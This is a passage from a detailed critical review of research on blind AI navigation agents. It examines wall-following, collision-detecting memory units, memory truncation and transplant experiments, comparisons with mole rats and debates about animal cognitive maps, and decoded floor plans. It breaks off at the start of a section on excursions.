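Since the clairvoyant Bug already turns in the right direction, the trained agent must save distance some other way. It may leave walls earlier. Suppose the line to the goal meets a thin wall with a door 2 m to the left, and the goal is 3 m behind the wall. Bug2 walks 2 m to the door, 2 m back along the far side until it meets the line, and then 3 m to the goal, 7 m in total. An agent that heads straight for the goal from the door walks about 5.6 m. The trained agent might also give up on an unpromising wall after a few metres, or use expectations about where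 doors tend to be. The comparison of scores doesn't show which it does.

The clairvoyant Bug is an upper bound only for the version of the algorithm that Wijmans and colleagues programmed, although they describe it as an upper bound for Bug algorithms. A version called Com1 leaves the wall once the way to the goal is clear and the robot is closer to the goal than it was at the last contact. With the same advice about left and right, Com1 might well have scored more than 0.46. The result shows that the agent learned something better than a basic wall-following rule, but a more sophisticated rule could match it.

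Both the Bug and the trained agent also depend on exact position readings. When McGuire and colleagues simulated Bug algorithms with noisy sensors, performance fell sharply, especially when errors in the robot's estimate of its own movement built up.

### Why the agent follows walls

Wijmans and colleagues were surprised that their agent spent most of each episode near a wall, because its training rewarded fast arrival and the shortest path usually crosses open floor. They suggest that the agent stays near walls because it can locate obstacles only by bumping into them and has no prior information about the building.

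Following a wall is a good way to search under these conditions. In a room of 5 by 4 m whose only exit is a door 0.9 m wide, the walls are 18 m long in total, so the door takes up 5% of their length. An agent that crosses the room in random straight lines reaches the door about once in 20 crossings. A crossing averages about 3.5 m, so the agent walks some 70 m before it gets out. An agent that follows the wall finds the door after about 9 m on average and 18 m at most. Training favours whatever behaviour earns the most reward across hundreds of buildings, and the time saved in finding exits can easily outweigh the extra metres walked along walls.

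Although the same buildings recurred throughout training, the network did not simply memorise them, because the coordinates changed with each episode. Every episode places the origin at the agent's starting point and aligns the axes with its starting direction, so the same coordinates refer to a different spot each time. A blind agent also cannot recognise the kitchen as a sighted one could, so it has no direct way of telling which building it is in.

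Wijmans and colleagues tested this explanation by training the same network in a single building, with coordinates fixed across episodes. They repeated the experiment in three buildings. The agents averaged an SPL of 0.99 in the buildings they trained in and took the shortest paths without following walls, but they reached 0% of their goals in any other building.

With fixed coordinates, a given position is always the same spot on the floor, so training can store in the weights which way to go from each spot to each goal. The agent then doesn't need to explore, and its memory has little to record about the building. These agents were as blind as the main agent and had the same network and training procedure, so neither blindness nor the reward is enough to produce wall-following. It seems to appear when a blind agent also lacks information about the building.

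This control changed both the number of buildings and the coordinate system, so it doesn't show how much each contributes. An agent trained in one building with coordinates that changed every episode would learn the floor plan but still have to work out where on it each episode began. It might follow walls briefly, until the pattern of contacts revealed its location, and then take the shortest path. The complete failure in other buildings is also less informative than it looks, because the agent had learned to link coordinates to particular places in its training building, and those links don't hold elsewhere.

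Time spent near walls is a poor measure of wall-following by itself, because any agent that is in a narrow corridor or cuts a corner tightly is close to a wall. The control helps address this weakness. Wijmans and colleagues show the paths of both kinds of agent side by side, and the single-building agents cross open floor where the main agent keeps to the edges.

### Detecting a wall from movement alone

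To follow a wall, the agent must detect when it touches one. It can do this in Habitat because the collision rule shortens a forward step into an obstacle or deflects it sideways. The table gives examples.

| Action | Change of position | Change of heading | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0.25 m straight ahead | 0° | The way was clear |
| Forward | 0.10 m straight ahead | 0° | An obstacle stopped the agent after 0.10 m |
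| Forward | about 0.22 m, at 30° to the heading | 0° | The agent slid along a wall at 30° to its heading |
| Turn | none | 10° | No information about obstacles |

In the third row, the agent keeps only the part of its movement that runs along the wall, which is $0.25 \times \cos 30° \approx 0.22$ m. A slide is especially useful because it runs parallel to the wall, so the agent can work out from one contact which way to walk to follow the wall.

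The sensor gives the agent's position relative to the start, so a single reading doesn't show whether the agent has collided with something. If its forward coordinate is now 3.10 m, it may have moved freely from 2.85 m, or started from 3.00 m and hit something. The network has to store the previous position in memory and compare it with the current one.

Wijmans and colleagues tested whether the result of this comparison is present in the agent's memory. They trained a decoder to predict from the memory whether the last action had led to a collision. The decoder was a linear classifier, which means that it multiplied each of the 3,072 numbers in the memory by a fixed weight, added up the results and compared the total with a threshold:

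$$\text{collision if}\quad w_1 m_1 + w_2 m_2 + \dots + w_{3072}\, m_{3072} + b > 0.$$

They trained it on a million examples, and it was correct 98% of the time on episodes not used in training.

To find the part of the memory that mattered most, the researchers then retrained the classifier with a penalty on the size of its weights, which pushes most of them to zero, and kept the ten numbers with the largest weights. A classifier using only these ten numbers, about 0.3% of the memory, still identified collisions with 96% accuracy.

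Finally, they plotted the ten numbers with t-SNE, a method that places points with similar values close together on a flat page. The points formed four clusters: one of collisions, one of forward steps without a collision, and two of turns.

### Whether the agent uses this signal

This result is more convincing than the same accuracy from a large decoder, because a linear classifier can do very little calculation. The length of a step is not a weighted sum of two positions, because it involves squaring the differences, and a short step means a collision only if the action was to move forward. The memory must therefore already contain the result of some non-linear processing. The network can also easily use this information, since each layer begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs.

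Wijmans and colleagues compare the 98% accuracy with 50% for random guessing, but that baseline is too low because turns never cause collisions and many forward steps don't either. If one step in five were a collision, a classifier that always answered "no collision" would be right 80% of the time. They also give no result for an untrained network, although they ran that control in their other experiments on memory, so we can't tell how much of the 98% is due to training.

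The four clusters are less impressive than they appear, for a similar reason. The previous action is one of the network's inputs, so a memory that just copied it would already separate forward steps, left turns and right turns. The network has to infer only whether a forward step was blocked.

Wijmans and colleagues write that their results strongly suggest the agent has learned a collision sensor, and they call the ten numbers "collision-detection neurons". The agent almost certainly uses some information about collisions, because contact is its only evidence of where the walls are, and it could hardly get around them in 95% of episodes without it. But it may not use these ten numbers. The penalty selects a small set that is enough for the classifier, and when several parts of the memory carry the same information, it tends to keep one and drop the others. The agent could be choosing its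 actions using the parts that the penalty dropped.

Researchers could test this by replacing the ten numbers, just after a collision, with values recorded after an unobstructed step. If the agent then kept pushing against the wall, the ten numbers would be part of how it detects walls. If it turned away as usual, it must be getting the information from elsewhere in its memory. They would also have to replace ten randomly chosen numbers in the same way, to rule out that any change of this size disrupts the agent's behavior.

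The classifier also covers only the most recent action. An agent could follow walls quite well by remembering its last few contacts and which side the wall was on. It would pass this test without storing where any wall had been a minute earlier.

### Comparison with blind mole rats

Wijmans and colleagues modelled the agent's limited senses on the blind mole rat, a rodent that lives almost entirely underground. In *Exploration and navigation in the blind mole rat* (2008), Avni, Tzvaigrach and Eilam placed twelve mole rats, one at a time, in an unfamiliar 2 m × 2 m arena and filmed each for half an hour. The animals first moved slowly around the edge, often stopping and backing up, and sped up on later laps. On average, they spent 98% of their time within 15 cm of a wall, an area that made up only 28% of the floor.

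Seven of the twelve also crossed the open centre, typically after at least two full laps. They made 78 crossings and bumped into the far wall in only one. In 70% of the crossings, they slowed down, paused or curved their path as they approached the wall. Avni and colleagues suggest that the first lap gives the animal a rough idea of the arena's size, which it later uses to judge when the wall is near. They also offer a simpler explanation for the wall-following, which is that mole rats live in tunnels as narrow as their bodies and get much of their information through their skin. *Comparison of the role of somatosensory stimuli in maze learning* supports this explanation. In that study, mole rats did better in a narrow maze than in a wide one, where they often stopped at junctions and pressed their sides against the walls.

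The simulated agent has no sense of touch, so something else must keep it near walls. But it has exact position readings, which a mole rat lacks. In *A subterranean mammal uses the magnetic compass for path integration* (2004), Kimchi, Etienne and Terkel studied how mole rats keep track of direction by leading them around the rim of a wheel-shaped maze to food at the centre, from which the animals had to choose one of eight tubes to return to their starting point. For some return trips, the researchers rotated the horizontal part of the magnetic field by 90°. After outward journeys of roughly 9 to 11 m, this shifted the average direction the animals chose to 71° from home, compared with 10° in the natural field. After shorter journeys, it made no significant difference.

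Kimchi and colleagues conclude that mole rats rely on their internal sense of movement for short trips and use the earth's magnetic field on long, winding ones, where errors in the internal sense would build up. *Alone, in the dark* (2022), a review of research on the species, notes that biologists still disagree about which organ detects the field. Wijmans and colleagues describe the agent's perception as similar to a mole rat's, but the animal has a much richer sense of its surroundings and a much less reliable sense of its own position than the agent does.

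## How far back the memory reaches, and what happens when it is transplanted

The blind agent would have to remember much more than its latest collision to avoid a dead end it left three hundred steps ago. Wijmans and colleagues tested how far back the agent's memory reaches by shortening it, then tested how useful the memory is by giving it to a second agent.

### Cutting the memory short

For the first test they took the trained agent and allowed it only its last $k$ sets of readings. At every step they emptied the memory, ran the network through those $k$ readings in order, and let the agent act on the result. The memory at step $t$ then comes from

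$$m_{t-k} = 0, \qquad m_i = F(m_{i-1}, x_i) \quad \text{for } i = t-k+1, \dots, t.$$

If $k$ is 50, the agent's memory at step 400 begins at step 351. The agent still receives its position and the goal's coordinates with every reading, but it has lost whatever it found out about the building in the first 350 steps.

With $k = 1$, the agent reached almost none of its goals. Performance rose with $k$ and levelled off at about 1,000 steps, half the actions an episode allows. The agent walks 89 m on average in 1,000 steps, or about 9 cm per step. An unobstructed forward step covers 25 cm, so the agent must spend much of its time turning or pushing against obstacles.

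Erik Wijmans, the lead author, concluded in Georgia Tech's *Like Humans and Animals, AI Agents Find Their Way Through Memory* (2023) that the agents tend to remember "at least the past thousand interactions". The curve supports a weaker claim, because a memory budget of 1,000 steps doesn't restrict a journey that takes 300. With an average shortest path of 13.2 m and an efficiency of 0.66, the agent walks roughly 20 m, or about 225 steps at 9 cm each. Most journeys therefore fit well within the budget, and any improvement between budgets of 500 and 1,000 steps must come from the minority that are long and difficult. On those, the agent seems to depend on information that is hundreds of steps old.

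The near-zero score at $k = 1$ is also suspicious. The simple goal-follower of Savva and colleagues has no memory and still reached 12% of its goals in the Matterport3D buildings. The trained network with $k = 1$ receives every reading that the goal-follower uses and does worse, so lack of information can't explain its score. A better explanation is that the test puts the network in a situation it never encountered in training. During training, its memory is empty only at the first step of an episode, when the position reading is zero. In the test, its memory is empty while the reading puts it, say, 7 m from the start.

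Wijmans and colleagues accept that the truncated agent is operating outside its training conditions. They argue that, from the agent's perspective, it is still in a valid episode that started somewhere else, although it might not have chosen the same actions from there. Even this description seems generous, since their formula feeds in the original readings, and a real episode always starts at the origin.

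Wijmans and colleagues answered this objection better by training new agents with a fixed memory budget from the start, so that they were used to a short memory. These agents did better than the truncated one at the same $k$, which confirms that part of the truncated agent's collapse in performance came from the unfamiliar conditions. But performance still rose with the budget, and an agent with $k = 256$, or about 23 m of travel, did not match one with unlimited memory. They could not train agents with larger budgets, because an agent that rebuilds its memory at every step needs $k$ network updates per action, and training with $k = 128$ takes 128 times as much computation.

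This second curve has a weakness too, because some agents did worse than others with a shorter memory. The researchers suspect this is a side effect of the method. A budget of $k$ multiplies the data behind each training update by about $k$, and very large batches can make a network learn worse. If they are right, the shortfall at 256 steps may be partly a training problem.

The two tests have different flaws but support the same conclusion, so it is reasonable to believe that the agent needs old information. Neither test shows what that information is. A Bug2 robot may have to remember its last point of contact, which is just a single pair of coordinates, for hundreds of steps, and without that memory it would fail just as the truncated agent does. An agent that decided early on to keep the wall to its left would also have to remember that decision.

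### The transplant

To find out what the memory is useful for, Wijmans and colleagues copied it into a probe agent. Below, S is the start of the journey and T is the goal.

1. The blind agent walks from S to T in a building it has never entered. When it stops, the researchers copy its memory.
2. They place a probe agent in the same building, at S if it is to repeat the journey and at T if it is to go back. The probe agent has the same sensors and network design, but its own weights.
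3. They load the copied memory into the probe agent in place of the usual zeros. It starts with the first agent's final heading and uses the same coordinate system, so a given pair of coordinates refers to the same spot for both agents.
4. The probe agent walks to its goal, and they compare its path with the shortest one.

The probe agent needs its own training, because an ordinary navigation network always starts an episode with an empty memory. It trains in the same buildings as the first agent, with the same reward and procedure. Its training signal never changes the first agent's weights, so the first agent is not trained to store information for the probe agent. (Some later training methods deliberately pass the signal back, using blind helper agents.) The test buildings are new to both networks, so any information the probe agent has about their layout before it moves must have come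 from the first agent's journey.

On the repeated journey the probe agent had an SPL of 0.850, while the first agent's was 0.629. The results were so surprising, Wijmans told Georgia Tech, that the first instinct was to suspect a mistake in the experimental design. The paper notes that the best sighted agents, with colour and depth cameras, score 0.84 on this task, and suggests that a blind agent's memories are as valuable as vision. This comparison overstates the value of the memories, because the sighted agent is entering the building for the first time, whereas the probe agent benefits from an earlier visit. The sighted agent's average also includes the episodes that the blind agent failed, which the probe agent never had to attempt.

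### How much of the gain comes from memory

The same selection inflates the probe agent's apparent gain over the first agent. Wijmans and colleagues dropped the 50 of 1,008 episodes in which the first agent never arrived, because it had no memory of a complete journey to pass on. The first agent's average of 0.629 includes those episodes as zeros, while the probe agent's 0.850 leaves them out. A fair comparison uses the first agent's average over the journeys it completed, 0.66, so about 0.03 of the 0.22 gain comes only from the change of episodes.

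Two control experiments measure how well a probe agent does without useful memories. In one, the probe agent gets the same training and test but starts with an empty memory. In the other, the untrained-memory control, it starts with the memory of a random-weight network that the researchers led along the trained agent's path. Both controls scored about 0.72, which is 0.13 lower than the probe agent that started with the trained agent's memory.

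The empty-memory probe agent scored 0.72, which seems odd because the first agent scored only 0.66 on the same episodes, and both were blind and started in an unfamiliar building with nothing in memory. Wijmans and colleagues write that the two have identical information at the start, but this isn't quite true, because the probe agent starts with the first agent's final heading. If the goal lies due north of the start and the final heading is south, the first agent probably went past the goal and approached it from the far side, so the way in may be there. The final heading may therefore be a useful hint about the last few metres, even if it is a poor guide to the first move, as the researchers remark elsewhere in the paper. The probe agents also trained on a slightly different set of episodes, which excluded those the first agent failed. Either difference could account for some of the 0.06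 gap.

Both controls share this cause, whatever it is. The empty-memory probe agent has the same heading, episodes and training as the one with the transplanted memory, so the two differ only in the memory. The right estimate of the memory's contribution is therefore 0.85 − 0.72 = 0.13, and the 0.22 in the headline comparison is too high.

A gain of 0.13 is still large. It closes nearly half the gap between the empty-memory probe agent's score and a perfect 1, even though no single journey could reveal every shortest path. The transplanted memory raised the success rate by about 4 percentage points, which can add at most about 0.04 to the average score, so most of the gain, at least about 0.09, must come from shorter paths. Wijmans and colleagues repeated the experiment with five pairs of agents, so the result doesn't depend on a single network.

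### What the untrained memory rules out

The untrained-memory control was no better than an empty memory. Wijmans and colleagues conclude that an LSTM's structure alone doesn't produce useful spatial representations, and that the agent learned to build them. This is right, but the control is weaker than it looks, because an untrained LSTM forgets quickly. Its weights are usually small and random, so the fraction $f$ of each old value that survives a step is close to 0.5. After 20 steps, about a millionth remains. The untrained network therefore reaches the goal with almost no trace of the early part of the journey, even though the researchers led it along the path.

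The untrained network's memory should still hold traces of the last few positions and headings, but these gave the probe agent no measurable advantage. The useful part of the trained agent's memory must then come from earlier in the journey, unless the probe agent couldn't decode the untrained network's record of the final steps.

The control doesn't rule out that the trained agent stored only a log of where it had been. An ordinary program could save the agent's position once per metre and give the list to the probe agent. The list would contain no walls or floor plan, but a probe agent could learn to use it well. Wijmans and colleagues didn't run this comparison, which would be the most useful one to add.

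They also didn't report a transplant from an unrelated building, but this omission matters less because the probe agent would probably score no higher with such a memory than with an empty one. The memory could help only by putting the agent's network into some generally favourable state, and a network that needed such a state could learn to reach it by itself within the first few steps.

### The journey back

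To test whether the first agent had stored a list of its actions, such as "forward nine times, then turn left", Wijmans and colleagues also sent probe agents from T back to S. Such a list would be much more useful for repeating the journey than for returning, but with the trained agent's memory, the probes did equally well in both directions, within the margin of error.

This is good evidence that the memory isn't a simple list of actions, but it isn't decisive, because a network trained on return journeys could learn to reverse a list. A log of positions wouldn't need reversing. If the first agent passed through (0, 0), (4, 0) and (4, 3), a probe agent with a GPS+Compass sensor can walk through those points in either order, because it can tell from its own position readings when it has reached each one.

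### Leaving out the dead ends

Wijmans and colleagues next investigated why the paths were shorter. They marked excursions by hand in 216 randomly chosen episodes and found at least one in 62% of them. There were 0.95 excursions per episode on average, and the average excursion lasted 101 steps and covered 8.2 m. That is about 7.8 m of excursion per episode, roughly the whole difference between the agent's 20 m path and the 13 m shortest path. A probe agent that only skipped the excursions would therefore come close to the shortest path.

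To measure whether it skips them, they compared the two paths point by point. For paths $A$ and $B$, let

$$D(A, B) = \text{the average walking distance from a point on } A \text{ to the nearest point on } B.$$

This quantity depends on the order of the paths. Suppose the first agent walks down a 10 m corridor and on the way goes 4 m into a side room and back, for a total of 18 m. The probe agent walks only the corridor. Every point on the probe agent's path is also on the first agent's path, so $D(\text{probe}, \text{first}) = 0$. In the other direction, the 8 m inside the side room lie 2 m from the corridor on average, so

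$$D(\text{first}, \text{probe}) = \frac{8 \times 2}{18} \approx 0.89 \text{ m}.$$

The researchers call the difference between the two (here 0.89) "excursion removal". The table lists excursion removal and SPL on the repeated journey for the three kinds of probe agent.

| Memory at the start | SPL, S to T | Excursion removal, S to T | Excursion removal, T to S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | about 0.72 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
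| From an untrained network | about 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| From the trained agent | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

The trained agent's memory more than doubles the figure. The controls are also above zero, which is consistent with their paths being somewhat better than the first agent's. On the return journey, the untrained memory does slightly better than the empty one, and the difference exceeds the stated margins of error, so the untrained memory may be of some use.

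Wijmans and colleagues take these numbers to confirm that the probe agent is more efficient because it removes excursions. That is probably the main reason, given how much of each journey the excursions take up, but cutting corners also affects the measure. If the first agent follows two sides of an empty room 4 m square and the probe agent crosses it diagonally, the two averages are 1.41 m and 1 m. The score is then 0.41, although neither path contains an excursion. Counting how many of the hand-marked excursions the probe agent repeated would separate the two effects.

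The probe agent needs only a graph of places to skip a dead end, so a stronger claim that its memory contains a map has to be based on how it takes corners.

### Crossing floor the first agent never touched

Wijmans and colleagues make the stronger claim that the memory contains "anticipatory inferences" about unexplored floor. Their example is a probe agent that crosses a room diagonally when the first agent had followed its sides. As evidence they use $D(\text{probe}, \text{first})$, the average distance from the probe agent's path to the nearest point on the first agent's path. A probe agent that stayed on the first agent's path would score zero. They calculated the distance only for episodes in which the first agent's SPL was below its average of 0.629, because a nearly perfect first journey leaves little to improve. The average distance was 0.32 m on the repeated journey and 0.55 m on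 the return, with narrow margins of error.

These distances are small for a claim about unexplored space. The first agent hugs walls and the probe agent mostly doesn't, which could by itself produce such figures. The agents are 0.2 m across, so one that touches a wall has its centre 0.1 m from it. In a corridor 1 m wide, the middle is 0.5 m from the wall. A probe agent that walks down the middle is 0.4 m from the old path all the way along, even though it hasn't found a new route. An average of 0.32 m could also come from a few real diagonal crossings among many journeys close to the old path. The researchers illustrate one such crossing, but the average doesn't show how common they are.

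The paper also doesn't report the same distance for the control probe agents. An agent with an empty memory strays from the first agent's path too, since it doesn't know where that path went. Straying is interesting only when the journey is also shorter, as it is here.

The probe agent could make even a real diagonal crossing without having inferred that the floor was free. It can head for the goal using its sensor readings and go around anything it bumps into, which will usually work in a mostly empty room.

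### Navigating from memory alone

In a further experiment, Wijmans and colleagues set the GPS+Compass readings to zero, so the probe agent had only the transplanted memory and a record of its own last action. It could in principle still track its position by counting its turns and steps, since turns and unobstructed steps in the simulator are always the same size.

Collisions make this hard. Without position readings, the probe agent can't tell when a wall has stopped it. One fully blocked step throws its position estimate off by 0.25 m, which is more than the 0.2 m margin for success, and sliding along a wall makes the error worse. To reach the goal, the agent more or less has to know a clear path before it sets out.

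Training the probe agent required changes to the reward. The researchers rescaled the reward for progress by the length of the journey and added a reward for turning towards the shortest path. The probe almost always starts the return journey facing directly away from where it should go, and without the added reward it had trouble learning to turn round.

With these changes, the probe agent often completed journeys of up to 5 m. The return was easier than the repeat because the agent could make progress by turning round and walking forward, while its inherited heading gave no such clue on the repeat. Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the memory is enough to navigate short distances without outside information.

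This transplant result is the hardest to explain by the sensors, because there are none left. It shows that the memory contains at least the rough direction and distance of the goal, and the memory probably also contains some information about the route. That route information may be slight, though, because many 5 m journeys need at most one turn.

### Chimpanzees, bees and the trouble with shortcuts

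The transplant resembles a well-known animal experiment. In the early 1970s the psychologist Emil Menzel carried young chimpanzees one at a time around an enclosure they knew well, while an experimenter hid food in various places. He then released each animal. The chimpanzees remembered where the food was and took shortcuts between the hiding places instead of retracing the winding route along which they had been carried. A probe agent also receives information from a journey whose route it didn't choose, and both experiments test whether the subject then takes a better route.

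Many researchers cited Menzel's result as proof of a cognitive map. Bennett (1996), in *Do Animals Have Cognitive Maps*, disagreed, and the reasons apply surprisingly well to simulated agents. Tolman, O'Keefe and Nadel had all treated new shortcuts as the mark of a cognitive map. Bennett listed three simpler ways in which an animal could appear to take one:

- It may have used the path before, so that the shortcut isn't new.
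- It may be using path integration, which gives the straight line back to an earlier position without any memory of the surroundings.
- It may recognise a familiar landmark from an unfamiliar angle, walk towards it, and carry on from there in its usual way.

The third explanation cast doubt on the chimpanzee evidence, because the animals could have walked towards a tree they knew and recognised the hiding place when they got near. It also undermined a 1986 claim that honeybees fly directly between two feeding sites they have only visited from the hive. Several groups failed to repeat that finding, or could repeat it only when the bees could see prominent landmarks near the other site. Bennett reviewed published claims of cognitive maps in insects, birds, rodents, primates and humans, and found none that had excluded all three explanations, or even the last two. Bennett recommended that researchers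 stop using the term "cognitive map".

Later work has weakened the case against cognitive maps in animals but has not settled the question. Miller (2021), in *Taking shortcuts in the study of cognitive maps*, discusses a study that tracked fruit bats from their first flight, so the researchers knew where each bat had been. The bats took new shortcuts, both within their home ranges and from outside them. Bouchekioua and Blaisdell (2021), in *Spatial inference without a cognitive map*, know of only three studies that ruled out path integration, and all three found clear evidence of new routes. But they propose a model that produces such routes without a cognitive map, by combining path integration with chains of learned associations. On their account, even a shortcut that passes Bennett's tests would not prove that the animal has a map.

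This weakens one of Wijmans's arguments. "Mammals build maps, insects build maps, and now AI agents build maps," Wijmans told Georgia Tech, suggesting that mapping may be the natural solution to navigation, which unrelated species and machines reach independently. The argument assumes that animals are known to build maps, but this is still unsettled, for insects in particular.

### Which simpler explanations survive for the probe agent

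A simulator removes some of Bennett's problems. The researchers have a complete record of the first agent's path in a building that is new to it, so they can check whether it has crossed a given stretch of floor before. The great advantage of blind agents for this kind of study is that they can't recognise anything from across a room, so landmarks aren't a problem either.

The simulator performs path integration for the probe agent, so a direct walk to the goal doesn't show that the transplanted memory helped. A control probe agent with empty memory receives the same position readings and coordinates but reaches only 0.72. The additional 0.13 therefore can't come from path integration alone and must come from something the first agent learned about the building.

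That something could still be modest. Suppose the first agent's memory contained only the coordinates of three or four waypoints, such as the doorways that led towards the goal. A probe agent could walk straight from each to the next, skipping the dead ends and cutting across the corners of rooms. It would do equally well on the way back, and over a few metres it could navigate without its sensor by counting steps. A handful of waypoints would therefore produce every result described above. Bennett mentions a model of insect navigation with a similar implication, in which an animal stores views of its surroundings, each with a direction and distance to the goal, and finds new shortcuts by adding these up.

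The blind agent has everything it needs to build a real map. *Computations on Metric Maps in Mammals* (Gallistel and Cramer, 1996) describes how an animal could build one by combining its own position in a fixed frame of reference with the position of a feature relative to its body. The GPS+Compass sensor supplies the first position, and a collision supplies the second. If the agent is at (3.0, 1.0), facing along the first axis, and hits a wall head-on, the wall is one body radius ahead, at (3.1, 1.0). Each such contact gives one point on the plan of the building, and calculating it takes only an addition. It would not be surprising if the network had learned to do this, but a good score for the probe agent doesn't show that it did.

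Whether the transplant demonstrates a map depends heavily on the definition of a map. Bennett attributes a broad definition to the psychologist Charles Gallistel, under which any representation of space counts, so a few waypoints would qualify. They would also meet the weak definition that Wijmans and colleagues use. The transplants don't test for a map in O'Keefe and Nadel's much stricter sense.

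All of the transplants ran between S and T, the endpoints of the first agent's journey. A better test would send the probe agent somewhere else, such as the far end of a side room that the first agent had entered and left. Remembered waypoints on the way to T would help little there, but a map of everything the first agent had touched would lead the probe agent to the right door. Wijmans and colleagues did not run this test, but they did try to read the floor plan and the agent's past positions directly from its memory.

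## Maps and past positions decoded from a blind agent's memory

Wijmans and colleagues looked for a floor plan directly by training a decoder to turn the blind agent's final memory into a top-down map of the building. They trained other decoders to predict the agent's position some steps earlier and some steps later. The maps are rough, and the decoded paths get vaguer further back in time, but both are well above their controls. It is less clear how much of each map comes from the agent's memory and how much the decoder adds.

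### Turning 3,072 numbers into a floor plan

The order of the numbers in the memory doesn't show which parts of the house they describe, so the decoder has to learn this from examples. It first compresses all 3,072 numbers to 512, then expands these to 4,608, arranged as 128 grids of 6 by 6 cells. Four more stages each double the side length of the grids, from 6 cells to 96. These stages apply the same small filters everywhere on the grid, but they also receive each cell's coordinates, so they can treat the middle of the map differently from its edges. The last layer gives each of the 9,216 cells one score for "free to walk on" and one for "not free". The result is an occupancy map in a frame of reference that stays fixed when the agent turns.

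To train the decoder, the researchers ran the finished agent through episodes in its training buildings and recorded its memory at 30 evenly spaced moments in each episode. They compared the decoder's output with the true floor plan and kept the agent's weights frozen. They then tested the decoder on the final memories from 5,000 episodes in buildings that were new to both networks.

The decoder makes predictions only for cells within 2.5 m of the agent's path, since a blind agent has little basis for predicting rooms further away. Along a straight stretch, this gives a band 5 m wide. The agent's body is 0.2 m across and sweeps only 4% of that band, so nearly all the predictions are for floor the agent never touched.

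### How accurate the maps are

Wijmans and colleagues score the maps by intersection over union (IoU), which compares the predicted free floor with the true free floor:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{number of cells free in both maps}}{\text{number of cells free in at least one map}}$$

Here is a small example, with 1 for a free cell and 0 for any other:

$$\text{true} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{predicted} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&0\\0&0&1&0\\0&1&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

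Each map has six free cells, and four cells are free in both. Eight cells are free in at least one map, so the IoU is 4/8, or 50%. Cells that both maps mark as not free don't count. A predicted map with no free cells would agree with the true one on half of the twelve cells, but its IoU would be zero.

The average IoU was 32.5% with the trained agent's memory and 12.5% with an untrained network's. The difference is statistically significant (p ≤ 0.00001), but the 5,000 episodes are not independent because many took place in the same buildings. The researchers seem to have used the same validation data to decide when to stop training the decoder and to measure its accuracy, which would slightly inflate both figures.

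An IoU of 32.5% is low in absolute terms. If a predicted map contains as much free floor as the true one, an IoU of 32.5% means that only 49% of the cells it marks as free are actually free, and an IoU of 12.5% means that only 22% are. A conventional robot that planned its route on such a map would keep running into walls.

But IoU is also a strict measure. Suppose the decoder draws a 1 m wide corridor with the right length and direction, but half a metre too far to one side. The true and predicted corridors then share a strip 0.5 m wide out of a total width of 1.5 m, so the IoU is 33%. An average score could therefore come from an impressive map that has the right layout in slightly the wrong place, or from an unimpressive, shapeless patch around the agent's path.

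A decoder that marked every cell as free would get an IoU equal to the share of scored cells that are free. In a 1 m corridor with nothing walkable behind the walls, that share is a fifth of the 5 m band, or 20%. In the middle of a large room, it is close to 100%. Wijmans and colleagues don't report the average share, so we can't tell whether an IoU of 32.5% is better than marking every cell as free.

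The way the decoder was trained may also have lowered the untrained network's 12.5% score. The training formula gave cells that are not free three times the weight of free ones, which can push a decoder with little information to mark doubtful cells as not free, lowering its IoU. The researchers report a second measure that counts both kinds of cell equally for sighted agents, but not for the blind agent.

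### The second wall

The paper includes one average prediction and one good one. The researchers note that when the agent has walked close to one wall, the decoder often draws a second wall parallel to it, forming a corridor. The appendix adds a very poor prediction, showing that the decoder sometimes makes large mistakes, and, for comparison, an average prediction from the untrained network's memory.

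Wijmans and colleagues take the second wall as a sign that the decoder can accurately predict the layout of places the agent has not visited. The agent may have bumped into the opposite wall earlier and kept a record of it, or it may have learned that walls often come in pairs and stored that expectation along with the first wall. Or only the decoder may have learned this. A long straight path beside a wall usually means a corridor, so a decoder trained on hundreds of floor plans can draw the other side even if the agent's memory contains no trace of it.

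The researchers accept part of this. They write that predicting unseen places also requires knowledge of how buildings are generally laid out, and that the agent's memory is therefore "necessary but not sufficient". They don't establish whether that general knowledge is in the agent or in the decoder.

### Where the agent has been

The decoders for past positions are smaller, with three layers that end in three numbers, the change in position along each axis. The researchers trained a separate decoder $f_k$ for each number of steps $k$, up to 256, and added its output to the agent's true current position $s_t$ to estimate where the agent had been:

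$$\hat{s}_{t-k} = s_t + f_k(m_t)$$

They report the error in metres and also relative to how far away the earlier position is:

$$\text{relative error} = \frac{\lVert \hat{s}_{t-k} - s_{t-k} \rVert}{\lVert s_{t-k} - s_t \rVert}$$

If the agent was 4 m from its present position and the estimate is 1 m off, the relative error is 0.25. A decoder that always gave the agent's present position as its past position would have a relative error of 1.

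For the agent's position 100 steps earlier, the relative error was 0.55 and the absolute error was 1.0 m. For comparison, the researchers trained a second set of decoders on memories from the wrong journeys, so these could learn only how far and in which direction the agent tends to move. Their relative error was 1.0 and their absolute error was 3.2 m. The agent walks about 9 cm per step, or about 9 m in 100 steps, so an error of 1.0 m is fairly good. That would usually be accurate enough to identify the right room, but not to find a 0.9 m doorway.

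The error in metres is less than a third of its chance level, while the relative error is more than half of its own. This can happen because the relative error becomes very large when the agent has returned close to the past position being estimated. An estimate that is 1 m off has a relative error of 0.2 if the agent is 5 m from that position, and 2 if it is half a metre away.

The wrong-journey comparison shows that the memory contains information about this particular journey, but it doesn't show that the information is there because of training. The result at 100 steps probably does depend on training, because an untrained LSTM forgets far too quickly to hold a position for that long.

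### Where the agent is going

The decoders also beat chance on both measures when predicting ten steps ahead. The agent can move at most 2.5 m in ten steps, and its memory contains its heading and the direction of the goal, so the decoders could succeed even if the agent had no plan. For predictions further ahead, the error in metres was no better than chance, and the relative error was worse than chance.

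Wijmans and colleagues found that backtracking causes the large errors. When the agent is walking towards the goal, the decoder's best prediction is that it will keep going. Suppose the decoder predicts that the agent will be 4 m further on, but the agent finds a dead end, turns round and ends up only 0.5 m ahead of where it started. The prediction is off by 3.5 m, a relative error of 7. A few such cases can push the average above 1, even if most other predictions are good.

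The decoder can't predict this backtracking because the agent has no information about the dead end yet. The researchers write that an agent trained to arrive quickly would not take a path it knew would lead to backtracking. This is a little too strong, since an agent may sensibly try a room that has only a 40% chance of leading anywhere, but its memory still can't record in advance which rooms are dead ends.

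The poor long-range predictions are therefore weak evidence against a map. The agent spends much of its journey entering new places, and even a perfect record of where it has been would not show what lies ahead.

### Excursions are harder to decode

Wijmans and colleagues then checked whether the agent's memory keeps all parts of its path equally well. They used the 216 episodes in which they had marked excursions by hand, and sorted the past positions into three categories:

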